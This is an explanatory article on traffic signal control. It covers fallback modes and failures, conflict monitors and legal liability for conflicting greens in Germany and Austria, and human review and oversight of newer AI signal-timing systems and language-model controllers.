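| Mode | What sets the timings | What the junction loses |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control with failed detectors | The adaptive software, filling gaps with past data | Response to current traffic on the affected approaches |
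| Fixed plan | A stored timetable | Response to changes across the network |
| Local operation | The roadside controller, within its own minimum and maximum greens | Coordination with other junctions |
| Flashing signals | Nothing; drivers stop or give way | Separate turns for conflicting traffic |
| Dark signals | Nothing | All instructions to road users |

In Dublin, a junction that loses contact with SCATS switches either to a timetable stored in its controller or to local operation. Coordination usually lapses briefly during such a handover, according to the National Academies survey. In North America, when a conflict monitor shuts down a junction's normal signals, the lights usually flash instead.

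Signals without back-up power go dark in an outage. Only about 20% of more than 5,400 signals around Washington, DC, had back-up power, according to the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments' *One Year After Jan. 26, 2011 Snow Event, Transportation Coordination and Preparedness* (2012). Most of that 20% had batteries that take over immediately.

The roadside controller enforces its minimum greens and intergreens in every mode, including local operation. A limit set only in the central software stops applying when the controller loses its connection. Suppose the engineer responsible for the care-home crossing has capped the cycle at 70 seconds in SCATS, but the timetable stored in the controller still has a 110-second cycle. If the communications cable broke, the controller would run the 110-second cycle, bringing back the long waits. To prevent this, the engineer has to set the limit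 in both SCATS and the controller's timetable, and keep both up to date.

### Two days without a central computer

A fallback can also fail because it depends on the part that has broken. Montgomery County, Maryland, which used its own system rather than SCOOT or SCATS, ran about 750 signals from a central computer installed around 1980. The computer coordinated the signals and lengthened green lights on busy roads at rush hour.

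Montgomery County's traffic control system crashed just before midnight on 3 November 2009. Crews restarted it, but it had crashed again by three in the morning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009). The signals stayed lit and kept changing, so county officials insisted that safety was never at issue. But the signals were no longer coordinated and didn't switch to their rush-hour settings, which caused gridlock.

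Crews adjusted about 200 signals by hand, using reports of jams from bus drivers and a traffic-spotting aeroplane. Meanwhile, engineers traced the fault to the connection between the computer and the signals, checked their diagnosis with a retired contractor and replaced a part. The last signals came back under central control at 11 p.m. on 5 November.

The operators in Montgomery County had much of what those in Anaheim lacked. They knew about the failure at once, had the authority to act, and knew what the signals should have been doing. But they had no fallback that could change the timings without the central computer, and in nearly two days crews reached just over a quarter of the signals. Within about a month of the failure, they had fitted 200 junctions with equipment that could keep the signals on time without the central computer, and they planned to fit 200 more.

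The county already knew about the weakness. Montgomery County's *Traffic Signal System Modernization* (2014) lists a 2001 white paper on the state of the system and a risk assessment from April 2009, seven months before the crash. The county was already replacing the system and was due to finish in 2014. County councilman Mike Knapp called it "pretty scary" that the county relied on one computer with no back-up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic signals fixed after two painful days* (2009).

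When the council president asked what had caused the failure, Emil Wolanin, who ran traffic engineering, said such old equipment wasn't worth investigating. That may be sensible as engineering, but it leaves open who decided that the county could wait until 2014, and whether they understood what a failure would do. The old computer caused trouble in another morning rush hour in 2010, and the county replaced it in 2012.

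### Limits that nobody revisits

A limit works however fast the software runs, but it holds only what the engineer knew on the day of setting it.

If traffic on approach A grows by 15%, to 983 vehicles an hour, the 32-second cap on its green time lets only 960 through. The queue then grows by about 23 vehicles every hour, while approach B is still only 76% saturated. Without the cap, the software could keep both approaches at about 92% saturation. There may be no alarm, because no equipment has failed.

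Limits can also conflict with each other. With the original 855 vehicles, A becomes overloaded if a busier junction in the same region pushes the shared cycle from 60 seconds to 68. A's 32 seconds then come round less often, which cuts its capacity to 847, although its own traffic hasn't changed. An engineer who finds the cap years later can't tell whether it is safe to lift unless somebody recorded why it was set.

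The National Academies survey suggests that stale settings are common. It says one of the biggest myths about adaptive systems is that they can adjust themselves indefinitely. Some problems that agencies reported, such as long delays on minor movements and poor performance around roadworks, probably arose because nobody had updated the settings when conditions changed. Sixty percent of agencies said they didn't have enough staff to operate and maintain their systems fully. If an agency has neither its own experts nor money for consultants, its system can enter what the National Academies call a "hibernating" state, where it keeps running but its performance slowly declines. The agency may then leave it alone until replacing it with a conventional system.

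Most agencies were still satisfied with their systems. Seventy-nine percent said their systems had maintained their original performance, but most were relying on impressions, since only a few had evaluated them more than once. About 73% would install the same system again. That share was around 90% among agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions and 47% among the rest, probably because larger agencies can afford more staff and expertise.

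Some agencies may also have known their systems less well than they thought. Almost 35% used SCOOT, which at the time ran almost entirely on the OpenVMS operating system, yet only 14% named OpenVMS as their operating system. The mistake is small, but tracing requires somebody who understands the system, and a person's claim to understand it is weak evidence that they do.

Five of the 45 agencies had shut down some or all of their adaptive control. One blamed a poor detector layout, among other problems. Another had budget cuts and staff changes while roadworks were destroying its detectors. A third cited operational problems, a fourth couldn't combine the system with its control of motorway slip roads, and the fifth saw no benefit and had trouble with hardware and software. In these brief answers, no agency blamed a dangerous decision by the software. Others kept adaptive control but ran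 it only in heavy traffic, because ordinary vehicle-actuated signals react faster when roads are quiet.

In *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations*, Nader Nezhad and Mohammed (2026) examined signal logs, crash and violation records, and short videos from a network of more than 450 SCATS junctions in Doha, Qatar. They found that late at night, a disproportionate share of red-light running and near misses occurred around the stage in which opposing streams go straight ahead together, even though each of those stages was within the limits.

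The engineers reviewed 133 junctions and changed the rules at 117. At 98 of them, SCATS now skips the risky stage when traffic is light, typically between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and gives each direction its own green. At the other 19, it always skips one or more risky stages. The engineers also added three to four seconds to the time when every signal is red at critical approaches.

Red-light entries fell by about 18% at the treated junctions and stayed much the same at comparison sites. Severe near misses fell by more than 25%, while average delay rose by 3% to 5%. The figures come from consultants reporting on their own scheme, who give neither margins of error nor the number of junctions they filmed, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the comparison sites make the improvement less likely to be a coincidence.

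More agencies could do this kind of review. Modern signal equipment can record events up to ten times a second, but agencies vary widely in how they manage and use such records, according to Kittelson's *NCHRP Synthesis Report 659*. Reviews are also limited to what their authors choose to measure. For example, Nader Nezhad and Mohammed measured red-light entries, conflicts and vehicle delay, but left the effects on pedestrians and cyclists for later work.

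## Who answers when two conflicting directions get green

A signal system that gives green to two crossing streams at once is clearly at fault, however a city weighs drivers against pedestrians. Engineers have built two layers of protection against this into the roadside cabinet. German lawyers call the fault "feindliches Grün", or hostile green. Germany's highest civil court refused a driver compensation for a closely related fault in 1970, but ruled the other way on hostile green in 1986.

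### How the cabinet prevents it

The first protection is the controller, which checks every command from the central computer against its own timers. The usual British minimums are a seven-second green and a five-second intergreen. If the central computer asks for a change two seconds after the north-south road gets its green, the controller holds the request for five more seconds, ends the green, and then runs the full intergreen before giving the east-west road a green. The second green therefore can't start until 12 seconds after the first, whatever the central computer requests. A car that crosses the stop line at 36 km/h just as the green ends travels 50 metres during the intergreen, which is enough to clear most junctions.

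These timers stop bad commands, but they don't help if the cabinet itself is faulty. A load switch, an electronic relay between the controller and each lamp, turns the lamp's power on and off. If one sticks, a green can stay lit after the controller has ordered it off. A technician can also miswire the cabinet. Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit Operations Manual* lists both problems, along with controller faults, as causes of the conflicts the monitor detects.

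A conflict monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it doesn't depend on the controller being right. It compares the lit lamps with a table, prepared by engineers, of the signals that may show green together. A junction with n separately switched signals has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to classify. Two roads, each with a pedestrian crossing, have four signals and therefore six pairs. Traffic on either road can run while people cross the other road, and both crossings can run together. The other three pairs are forbidden. Eight signals make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120, which is still few enough for an engineer to check one by one.

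Some entries need more thought, such as those for the flashing yellow arrows often used at American junctions. These arrows let drivers turn across oncoming traffic after giving way, so the two movements overlap on purpose. Eberle Design's *MMU2-1600G series Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2020) covers 16 configurations for them.

The monitor reacts much faster than a person could. One model, built to an older standard of the American electrical manufacturers' association (NEMA), ignores conflicts shorter than 200 milliseconds and treats any longer than 450 as a fault, according to EDI's *NSM-3E NEMA TS-1 Enhanced Signal Monitor Operations Manual* (2017). The lower limit is presumably there so that a flicker doesn't shut down the junction. The monitor typically reacts at 350 milliseconds, by which time a car at 50 km/h has moved about five metres.

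The current standard, TS 2 (NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements*, 2021), adds a high-speed data link between the controller and the monitor.

Once the monitor detects a fault, the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for flashing red on every approach, so all drivers have to stop before they go.

The monitor can still fail if its table has a wrong entry or if someone has wired it badly. It also measures only voltages, so it can't detect that a lorry has knocked a signal head round to face the wrong road. Washington State's transport department has a standard method, WSDOT (2024), for testing the monitor supplied with each cabinet. Under the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012), a police officer directs traffic while technicians check on the street that the monitor responds to conflicting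 signals.

### A crash in Nuremberg

At about ten to nine on Sunday 14 July 1963, a driver on Marienstraße in Nuremberg entered one of the city's busiest junctions on a green light and collided with a company car coming out of Gleißbühlstraße, a one-way street to the right. The signal on the right-hand side of Gleißbühlstraße was dark, and roadworks hid the one on the left. Signs on both sides of that street gave its drivers priority. Each driver therefore had an official sign or signal to go, although only one had a green light.

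The driver on Marienstraße tried and failed to recover the cost from the company and its employee, then sued the city for 999 marks. Two lower courts rejected the claim. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) then rejected each of the driver's arguments in *BGHZ 54, 332* (1970).

The ordinary way to hold the city liable was to prove negligence. The rules required signs on both sides of a street only where necessary, and the judges accepted that officials could consider one visible signal enough for the two open lanes. The installation had no safeguard against a failed red lamp, but it had been state of the art when the city built it. Whether the city was to blame for the dark lamp was no longer in dispute, because the driver hadn't appealed the first court's ruling on that point.

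The driver also argued that the city should pay for harm caused by its signals even if nobody was at fault, as railways and vehicle owners do. The judges replied that parliament had created this kind of liability only for particular dangers and had left signals out, although it must have known about the problem. They added that if judges extended the liability themselves, it would take years of cases to settle its limits, such as whether a city would also have to pay when strangers removed a traffic sign.

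A third route was a judge-made claim that applies when an unlawful official act directly damages property. It doesn't require fault either. But the judges held that the city had at most created a danger, which led to damage only in combination with other circumstances, so the driver bore the loss.

A modern monitor might have prevented this crash. Eberle Design's monitor also reacts when every lamp in a signal loses voltage, but it could fail to detect a burnt-out bulb because the wires can still carry voltage to it.

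### How the court changed its position

Legal scholars attacked the 1970 ruling. Their main objection was that a priority sign orders drivers to cross, according to *Die Entwicklung der öffentlich-rechtlichen Gefährdungshaftung in Deutschland* (Ehlers, 2014), a thesis on the state's liability for dangerous activities. One critic, Hans Peter Bull, asked in the title of an article whether signal accidents were strokes of fate.

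The distinction between a danger and a direct effect was also hard to maintain. In 1979 the same court found a direct effect when gulls and crows, attracted by a public rubbish tip, ate the seed on neighbouring fields. As Ehlers points out, the judges could have treated the birds as a further circumstance, as they presumably had the other car in Nuremberg.

In 1971 the court refused compensation for a burst water main on similar grounds, and in 1977 parliament made the owners of pipes liable without fault. The State Liability Act of 1981 treated the failure of a technical device as a breach of duty if the device exercised public power in place of people, which fairly describes a traffic light. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the Act down in 1982 (*BVerfGE 61, 149*) because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The court also held that the constitution neither required nor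 ruled out direct liability of the state.

On 18 December 1986, the Federal Court of Justice expressly abandoned its earlier position and recognised a claim to compensation for hostile green under section 39(1)(b) of North Rhine-Westphalia's law on public-order authorities, which covers damage from an unlawful "measure". According to Ehlers, one reason was that a green light contains an order to cross the junction promptly, so it affects the driver directly. The other was that "measure" covers anything an authority does to avert danger, including physical acts, formal decisions and refusals to make them.

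Under this law, the driver doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed this in *Urteil III ZR 333/13* (2015), a case about betting shops. But the measure must be unlawful, so the judges in 1986 refused to call this liability for a dangerous activity. A city pays because its signal gave an unlawful order, not merely because junctions are dangerous. A driver who was partly to blame gets less compensation.

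Section 39 is the law of one German state. A court in Heidelberg, in a different state, took the opposite view in a ruling published in 1989. Where no such law applies, a driver may still have to prove negligence.

Austria's Official Liability Act also requires fault. In *1 Ob 274/62* (1963), the Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) considered a claim under that Act for a crash caused by a wrongly set automatic signal. A wrong setting is at least a person's mistake, but the court's summary mentions state, federal and city police, which suggests that even then it wasn't obvious which authority was liable.

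Fault-based claims work better for dangers that are visible and develop slowly. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH NJW 1980, 2194*, a car owner sued a city after his wife turned left one evening and hit another car at a gap in a central reservation, where a hedge about 1.2 metres high was growing. A hedge takes months to grow, so a court can reasonably ask who should have cut it and when. Fault is harder to prove when a relay in a locked cabinet fails, because it can fail the day after it passes inspection.

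### Who takes the blame

Conflicting green signals could create either a "moral crumple zone" or a responsibility gap. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the first term for cases where the person closest to an automated system is blamed despite having had little control over what went wrong. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Under German law, when a traffic official's negligence leads to a civil claim, the public employer pays and can recover the money from the official only for gross negligence, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Haftung von Behördenmitarbeitern*. In criminal law, simple negligence is enough to make an official personally guilty of causing injury or death, but only if that person, given their knowledge and abilities, could have foreseen and avoided the harm. By that test, an operator watching hundreds of junctions shouldn't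 be convicted over a stuck relay at one of them, but a technician who signed off a monitor test without doing it might be.

Prosecutions and personal claims seem to be rare. *Persönliche Haftung bei straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Anordnungen*, a legal opinion from the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, found only one documented case in which staff of a German road authority faced a personal claim. The opinion covers decisions about traffic rules, not signal faults, and the group has an interest in reassuring officials. Still, the opinion gives no sign that German courts routinely make junior staff pay.

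Drivers are more exposed to blame. After a crash under conflicting greens, both will insist their light was green. Because this fault is so rare, most people would conclude that one driver is lying or wasn't looking. Unless the signal cabinet kept a record, an innocent driver may have no way to prove otherwise.

An Austrian case, the OGH's *8 Ob 173/81* (1981), further tests Elish's idea. A police officer signalled to a driver to enter a junction against a red light, and the driver collided with a vehicle that had green. The court put the driver at fault. It held that the lights governed the junction as long as they showed anything except flashing amber, even if the signal stages were badly coordinated. Drivers should follow such a gesture from an officer only if they can do so safely.

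The driver is only partly a crumple zone in this case. The driver couldn't have corrected the signals and had an officer's permission to go, but was still in control of the car and could have looked for crossing traffic. Elish's criticism would apply more strongly to blaming a driver with an ordinary green light, who has every reason to expect the other road to have a red.

The Nuremberg case looks more like a responsibility gap, since the driver got nothing from the company, its employee or the city. But some crashes happen even though everyone took reasonable care, and then nobody should be blamed. The driver still needed someone to pay for the repairs, and the 1986 ruling solves that problem, at least in one state, without finding anyone to blame.

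The Nuremberg judges considered whether the signals were state of the art when the city installed them, but didn't discuss whether the city should have added a red-lamp safeguard later. Somebody presumably had the authority to order one. The tracing condition requires that person to have understood what the old equipment would do when a lamp failed, and a ruling about compensation doesn't establish whether they did.

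### What compensation leaves undone

Liability without fault can give a city a stronger reason to maintain its equipment than liability for negligence does. Suppose replacing old monitors would cost €40,000 a year and prevent one crash a year that does €50,000 of damage. If the city has to pay for every crash caused by conflicting greens, replacing the monitors saves it €10,000 a year. If only one claimant in four can prove negligence, the city expects to pay €12,500 a year in compensation, and keeping the old monitors is cheaper. A court might decide that keeping them was negligent, but only if the claimant found out that the city had done so.

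In practice, the incentive is weaker. When North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament debated its law in the 1950s, it rejected proposals to cover lost profit and non-material harm such as pain, so compensation can be much less than the victim's loss. Many cities also have liability insurance, which spreads the cost.

The larger drawback is that a claimant who doesn't have to prove fault has little reason to find out what caused the crash. Once the city accepts that both lights were green, it can pay and close the file, even if the type of relay that failed is in 200 other cabinets. A claimant who has to prove fault has a reason to investigate, but the city holds the evidence. Preventing another crash therefore requires an investigation whether or not anyone sues.

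An inquiry into a hostile green would need at least these records:

- the monitor's log of the fault, with the time and the voltage on each lamp
- the controller's log of the stages it ordered, and the timings it was using
- the conflict table as it stood that day, and the name of whoever last changed it
- the results of the last monitor test, and a list of everyone who has opened the cabinet since
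- commands from the control centre, with the operator's identity

Western Systems' *MMU2-16LE Series*, a vendor's product page, advertises a monitor with detailed event logs that help technicians find the cause of a fault. If the monitor logged a forbidden pair of signals that the controller never commanded, the inquiry should look for a stuck relay or crossed wires. If the controller did command the pair, the fault is in the controller or its settings. If neither device recorded a conflict, one driver probably ran a red light, although the monitor might also not record a conflict shorter than 200 milliseconds.

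The clocks also have to agree, because a conflict may last only 350 milliseconds before the monitor ends it. If the controller's clock is two seconds out, nobody can tell which command came first. Equipment that records events ten times a second would capture three or four readings during the conflict. Technicians need to copy the logs before they restart or replace anything.

The records should also show who gave the instructions. In the betting-shop case, a ministry had told authorities throughout the state to close private betting shops. The Bundesgerichtshof held that such a general instruction doesn't move liability from the city to the ministry, while a binding order about a particular case normally does. This suggests that a ministry would be liable for ordering a shorter intergreen at one junction. If a city followed a ministry rule for every junction in the state, the city would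 probably still be liable. The ruling concerned fault-based claims, and the court left open whether the same applies under section 39.

### Harms that don't fit in a table

Two crossing greens are dangerous regardless of the hour or who is on the road, so engineers can list the forbidden pairs before a junction opens. Each pair of signals is either allowed or forbidden, and the monitor can check for forbidden pairs by measuring voltages in a single cabinet.

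A conflict monitor can check the signals against a list of which greens conflict, but there is no such list for unfair waits. A red light outside a care home isn't wrong in itself, and no voltage reading shows when it has lasted too long for the people waiting. An engineer can enter a maximum wait in the controller, but neither the controller nor the monitor can detect that the maximum is too high.

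Ambulances are harder still, because the right signal depends on where the ambulance is and where it is going. A red light that is harmless now can lead to a patient's death a minute later. Priority equipment can request a green when an ambulance approaches, but two ambulances might approach on crossing roads. If one then has to wait at a red light, the monitor detects no fault, because the lamps are showing a permitted combination.

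It would also be harder to get compensation for these harms. Section 39 requires an unlawful measure, and a red light that follows an approved plan is hard to describe as unlawful. A resident who waits an extra 30 seconds has lost time and perhaps some dignity, but probably nothing a court would count as damage. The ambulance patient's loss could be severe, but the family would have to show that the signal rather than the traffic caused the delay, and that arriving earlier would have made a difference.

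The care home's residents may face a further obstacle, because they would be complaining about the rules themselves. The betting-shop ruling suggests that liability without fault works best when a device or an official departs from the rules. The court refused compensation in that case because the officials had correctly applied a national law that turned out to conflict with EU law. A signal plan isn't a statute, so the ruling doesn't settle what would happen at a junction.

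## Newer AI signal systems, with and without an engineer's approval

A bad signal plan can make people wait too long for years even when all the equipment works correctly, so the best time to catch it is before it goes into use. Some newer AI products allow for this by proposing new timings that take effect only after an engineer approves them. Other systems change the signals automatically as traffic builds up, while police or engineers watch. Cities now use both kinds of system, and the difference between proposing a change and making it also matters in law.

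### Timings that wait for an engineer

Green Light, a Google research project, needs no new equipment on the street. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, Google infers a junction's settings from its mapping data instead of asking the city for them. These settings include the cycle length, the split and the coordination with nearby signals. Google then models how traffic stops and starts at the junction, looks for improvements and sends them to the city as recommendations.

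Most of Green Light's recommendations in Boston are small, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. A typical one changes the offset between two neighbouring signals or moves a few seconds from one stage to another. If the city's engineers adopt it, they get a report on its effects within a few weeks. By May 2025, Boston had used Green Light at 114 junctions and the project was live in 18 cities, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reported that Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026 that runs to the end of 2027 and costs the city nothing.

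Google infers the signal settings and can get them wrong, but an engineer can easily catch such a mistake by checking the city's stored plan. For example, if Google infers a 90-second cycle when the actual cycle is 100 seconds, its advice on coordination may be useless.

Other mistakes are harder to see from the material Google supplies. Google Research measures the stops saved for drivers and the effect on traffic patterns, then estimates the climate benefit. These measures don't include how long people wait to cross. Suppose pedestrians cross a main road while the side road has a green light, and a recommendation moves four seconds of that green to the main road. If this cuts the time they have to start crossing from ten seconds to six in a 90-second cycle, their average wait rises from about 36 seconds to 39. The increase is small, but the engineer has to think of it without prompting.

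Miovision, a Canadian traffic technology company, launched a more ambitious product in May (Miovision, 2026). An AI assistant called Mateo identifies poorly performing junctions. A second program generates complete new plans with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate plans and keeps the better ones. Each plan sets the cycle, splits, offsets and order of the stages. A third program lets engineers compare the old and new plans side by side, send the approved one to the roadside controllers and keep a history of earlier versions.

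Miovision's engineers have more to check than Boston's, because the whole plan may be new. They also have more say, because the city chooses the software's goals, such as less delay, lower fuel use or better conditions for several kinds of traveller. Checking the resulting plan closely won't correct a careless choice of goals.

### What one approval covers

A stored plan for a three-hour morning peak, with three stages in a 90-second cycle, produces 360 stage changes every weekday. Miovision says that cities often retime their signals only every three to five years, so a single approval covers about 280,000 stage changes at one junction over three years.

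With a fixed plan, the engineer has in effect seen all 280,000 changes, because the plan repeats the same three, but hasn't seen the traffic it will have to handle in its third year.

Retiming signals is slow now partly because it is expensive. Miovision puts the usual cost at $3,000 to $5,000 per junction and says the work can take months. If software makes new plans cheap, cities will want them more often, and reviewers will have less time for each one.

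Suppose a city with 900 signals has two engineers who each spend eight hours a day reviewing plans, with one plan per junction. If the city retimes every signal once in four years, they review about one plan per working day between them. If it retimes monthly, they review 43 a day and have 22 minutes for each. Weekly retiming would leave about five minutes per plan. Even if the city still required an engineer to approve every plan, that approval would probably mean very little at the weekly rate.

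Google says that engineers can implement a recommendation in as little as five minutes once they have approved it. Miovision says that agencies can both review and deploy a new plan in a few clicks, but judging whether a plan is suitable for a junction takes more than that. Once every other step takes minutes, careful review is the slowest one left, and a manager who wants quicker results will try to shorten it first.

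### Systems that act on live traffic

Shanghai's traffic police developed their own system and run it inside their traffic management platform, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). Police began testing the system, which they call a large model, in March 2025 and had it working at 360 junctions by the end of the year, according to 杨's (2026) report from a police briefing.

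Experienced officers and signal specialists trained the model partly by correcting it. At first it raised traffic jam alarms when vehicles had only stopped briefly for pedestrians. The police compiled more than 6,000 examples of vehicles stuck in junctions, and the accuracy of these alarms rose from 84.4% to 96.7%. If accuracy here means the share of alarms that are correct, about one in thirty is still wrong.

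The police also said that putting a new signal plan into effect used to take one to two weeks and now happens in real time. Some of the earlier delay was presumably paperwork, but it also gave people time to object before a plan took effect.

Shanghai planned to reach 1,800 junctions by the end of October 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). It had passed 1,200 by July. On 5 December, 周 (2026) reported in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源 智能体治堵为“车多路少”开良方* that the city had reached 21 main roads, six districts and more than 1,800 junctions. It is unclear from the article whether the city met its target by the October deadline.

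It is less clear who can stop the system. *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes AI as having taken over traffic lights. In it, a veteran officer recalls that most of the force used to spend the morning peak adjusting signals by hand at one jam after another. The police own the system, so they can presumably switch it off, but none of these accounts specifies which officer may do that, on what grounds, or what fallback mode the signals would then enter.

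Sources on the model also do not state how many people are watching. Before the model existed, 新民周刊's *智慧上海，交通先行* (2020) reported that two officers and two other staff could cover the signals at every key point in Pudong, a district with 3,644 signalised junctions. If staffing is similar today, the team could intervene at only a few junctions at a time.

For some of the system's advice, Shanghai's traffic police draw up the signal plan themselves. Around the Wujiaochang shopping centres, the software traced regular jams to a narrow cycle lane and to poorly coordinated signals on one road. It recommended widening the lane and adding a red light that stops right-turning cars only when cyclists are queuing. The police's signal plan clears the queue at the next junction 12 seconds before releasing more traffic towards it. 周 reports that evening warnings of conflicts between cars and cycles fell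 from more than 300 a day to just over 20.

In that case people reviewed the advice and turned it into a plan, perhaps because somebody had to paint lines and install a lamp. A software-only change can be made without anyone reviewing it.

The Tongzhou district of Beijing changes how it controls traffic signals with the time of day, according to *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)*, a case summary from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. When traffic is light, each junction adapts alone. As traffic grows, the system coordinates stretches of road, and at peak times it coordinates the whole area and diverts traffic around the edge. ITU lists the system's response to exceptional conditions as a weakness and stresses the need for human oversight. ITU doesn't say who in Tongzhou may override the system, which an operator would need to know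 in exceptional conditions.

人民網日本語版's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) reports that a large model in Haidian, another Beijing district, can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. At four plans a second, there are far too many for an engineer to approve. At busy moments the system lengthens a green light by one to 15 seconds. This range looks like an operating limit, but the article doesn't say who chose it or who can change it. In November, 人民網日本語版's *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) reported that elsewhere in the city, a driver's phone announced that the green light ahead had just been extended by ten seconds.

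Hangzhou launched its City Brain, an older system, with the technology company Alibaba Cloud in 2016. *Free Flowing* (Li, 2019) reports that by 2019 it controlled half the signals at the city's expressway entrances and reassessed them every two minutes. Alibaba Cloud's Min Wanli told Li that watching all of the city's traffic video would take some 150,000 police officers working around the clock. Min was praising the software, but the figure also means that people could check little of its work by eye. Li doesn't say whether the city, the police or Alibaba could stop the system. Who has that power matters more in Hangzhou than in Shanghai, because the company that built the software isn't the authority responsible for the streets.

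### Results without a published method

Most of the bodies reporting these results built, bought or promoted the system in question:

| System | Reported result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions | Google, from early results in 12 cities |
| Miovision | Retiming up to 50% faster | Miovision |
| Shanghai, December 2026 | Speeds up 11.9% at junctions, 13.4% on main roads and 10.6% across districts | The city's traffic police |
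| Tongzhou | Speed up 15.6%, travel time down 32.5% | ITU's case summary |
| Haidian, 13 junctions | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Chinese state media |
| Hangzhou, 2019 | "Fluidity" of traffic up 15.3% | Li, without a named source |

None of these accounts describes a study design. Popular Science noted that Google hadn't published official numbers when it announced the results from the 12 cities.

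The Shanghai figures show why study design matters. The police reported that average speed rose by 12.9% at the first 360 junctions, 4.1% at 1,200 and 11.9% at 1,800. If these are simple averages and the earlier junctions kept their gains, speeds rose by an average of about 0.3% at the next 840 junctions and 27.5% at the 600 after that. More likely, the police changed the baseline or the way they measured. The first figure is also slightly off, because the speeds 杨 quotes, 21.87 and 24.53 kilometres an hour, give a rise of 12.2%. The speeds did at least come from an outside navigation company.

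Tongzhou's two figures are also hard to reconcile, because a 15.6% increase in speed should shorten a journey by about 13%, not 32.5%. They may describe different roads or hours. The systems may well work, but figures like these are of little use to an official deciding whether to keep one running or an engineer asked to approve its plans.

### Language models above the controller

The Chinese reports give few details about how much a large model decides by itself. Researchers have been more specific about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models can interpret a crash report and infer how the crash affects traffic, which an ordinary adaptive controller can't do.

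In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) argue against letting a language model switch the signals. The model responds too slowly for decisions needed in under a second, and it can make things up, for example by giving green time to a road blocked by a crash. Cities would also have to replace or upgrade a lot of equipment.

Their alternative puts the language model above a conventional adaptive controller. The controller calculates signal timings from measured queues and a few values that engineers normally fix in advance, such as how many vehicles a lane can discharge. The language model receives the time, place and type of an incident and uses a database built from past incident reports to adjust those values.

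Suppose a two-lane approach can discharge 3,600 vehicles per hour of green and receives 900 an hour, so it needs green for a quarter of the time. When a crash blocks one lane, the language model halves the discharge rate to 1,800, and a controller that matches green to demand then gives the approach half the cycle. If the language model assigns the crash to the wrong road, that road gets the extra green. The roadside controller still enforces the safety intervals, so the mistake would waste time rather than cause a collision. But an operator might not spot it because, as with SCATS's calibration factor, the maximum greens on the screen would look normal.

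Wei and colleagues have the language model check its own reasoning and update the database as it goes. This may catch some errors, but a model that misread the report once could misread it again. Their equations also restrict the adjusted values to a permitted set, so an engineer who defined that set would be limiting how the system operates. The design improved traffic control during incidents in four simulated cases with two adaptive methods, but they haven't tested it on a street.

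*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) adds a fixed filter after the language model. One program forecasts the queues and suggests the next signal change. The language model accepts, rejects or adjusts the suggestion and writes an explanation. The filter then checks the result against rules such as the minimum and maximum green times. In Shi's example, a green has lasted 25 seconds and the maximum is 45. The filter allows the model's ten-second extension, but would have cut a 30-second extension to 20.

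Shi reports no rule violations after filtering, again in simulation. This confirms that the filter works, but gives little evidence of whether the advice within the limits was good. The written explanations would help an engineer who later reviews a period of bad traffic, though nobody could read them as fast as the system produces them.

*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most cautious advice. It reviews 42 groups of studies, released up to August 2026, on AI agents that combine a language model with other material such as camera images, maps and traffic simulators. The review found these agents most useful for interpreting and explaining information and for coordinating specialist tools. It concludes that hard constraints, low-level control, safety fallbacks and final authority should stay with accountable people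 or with specialist systems that others can verify independently.

Their evidence supports the caution. In 14 of the 42 groups, the agent used the results of its actions to change later decisions. Researchers had tested 13 of those only in simulation and one in a controlled real-world trial. None of the 42 had reached sustained routine use or had substantial evidence about how the system fails. No study fully showed that an agent could handle conflicting evidence, such as the conflicting reports that are common after a crash.

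Sabir and colleagues left out reports with too little detail about their methods, so a city could be running such an agent every day without appearing in the review. Shanghai may be one such city.

### Who does the reviewing

If final authority is to rest with accountable people, transport agencies need staff who can exercise it. The National Operations Center of Excellence, a US body that supports road operators, held a half-day online meeting in June 2025 with 43 practitioners from 28 agencies. In polls reported in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025), ten of 29 respondents said their agency had a published AI policy, and two said it had a finished AI strategy. Fifteen of 20 said their agency offered no AI training.

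At the meeting, 21 people also answered a question about who would lead an AI project in traffic operations if it had to start immediately. Nine chose operations or engineering staff, five chose consultants, four chose IT staff, and three said it was unclear.

Kyle Nelson of Michigan's transport department told the meeting that a "human in the loop" isn't enough if that person approves the output after only a cursory look. Nelson wanted a subject expert to review it. Bridge engineers wouldn't want IT staff to approve an AI-designed bridge, and likewise an IT department shouldn't approve signal plans.

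NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* covers a two-day meeting of twenty agencies and national partner organisations in Sacramento. It says that by May 2026 their main question had shifted from whether to use AI to how to set it up, pay for it, contract for it, govern it and staff it.

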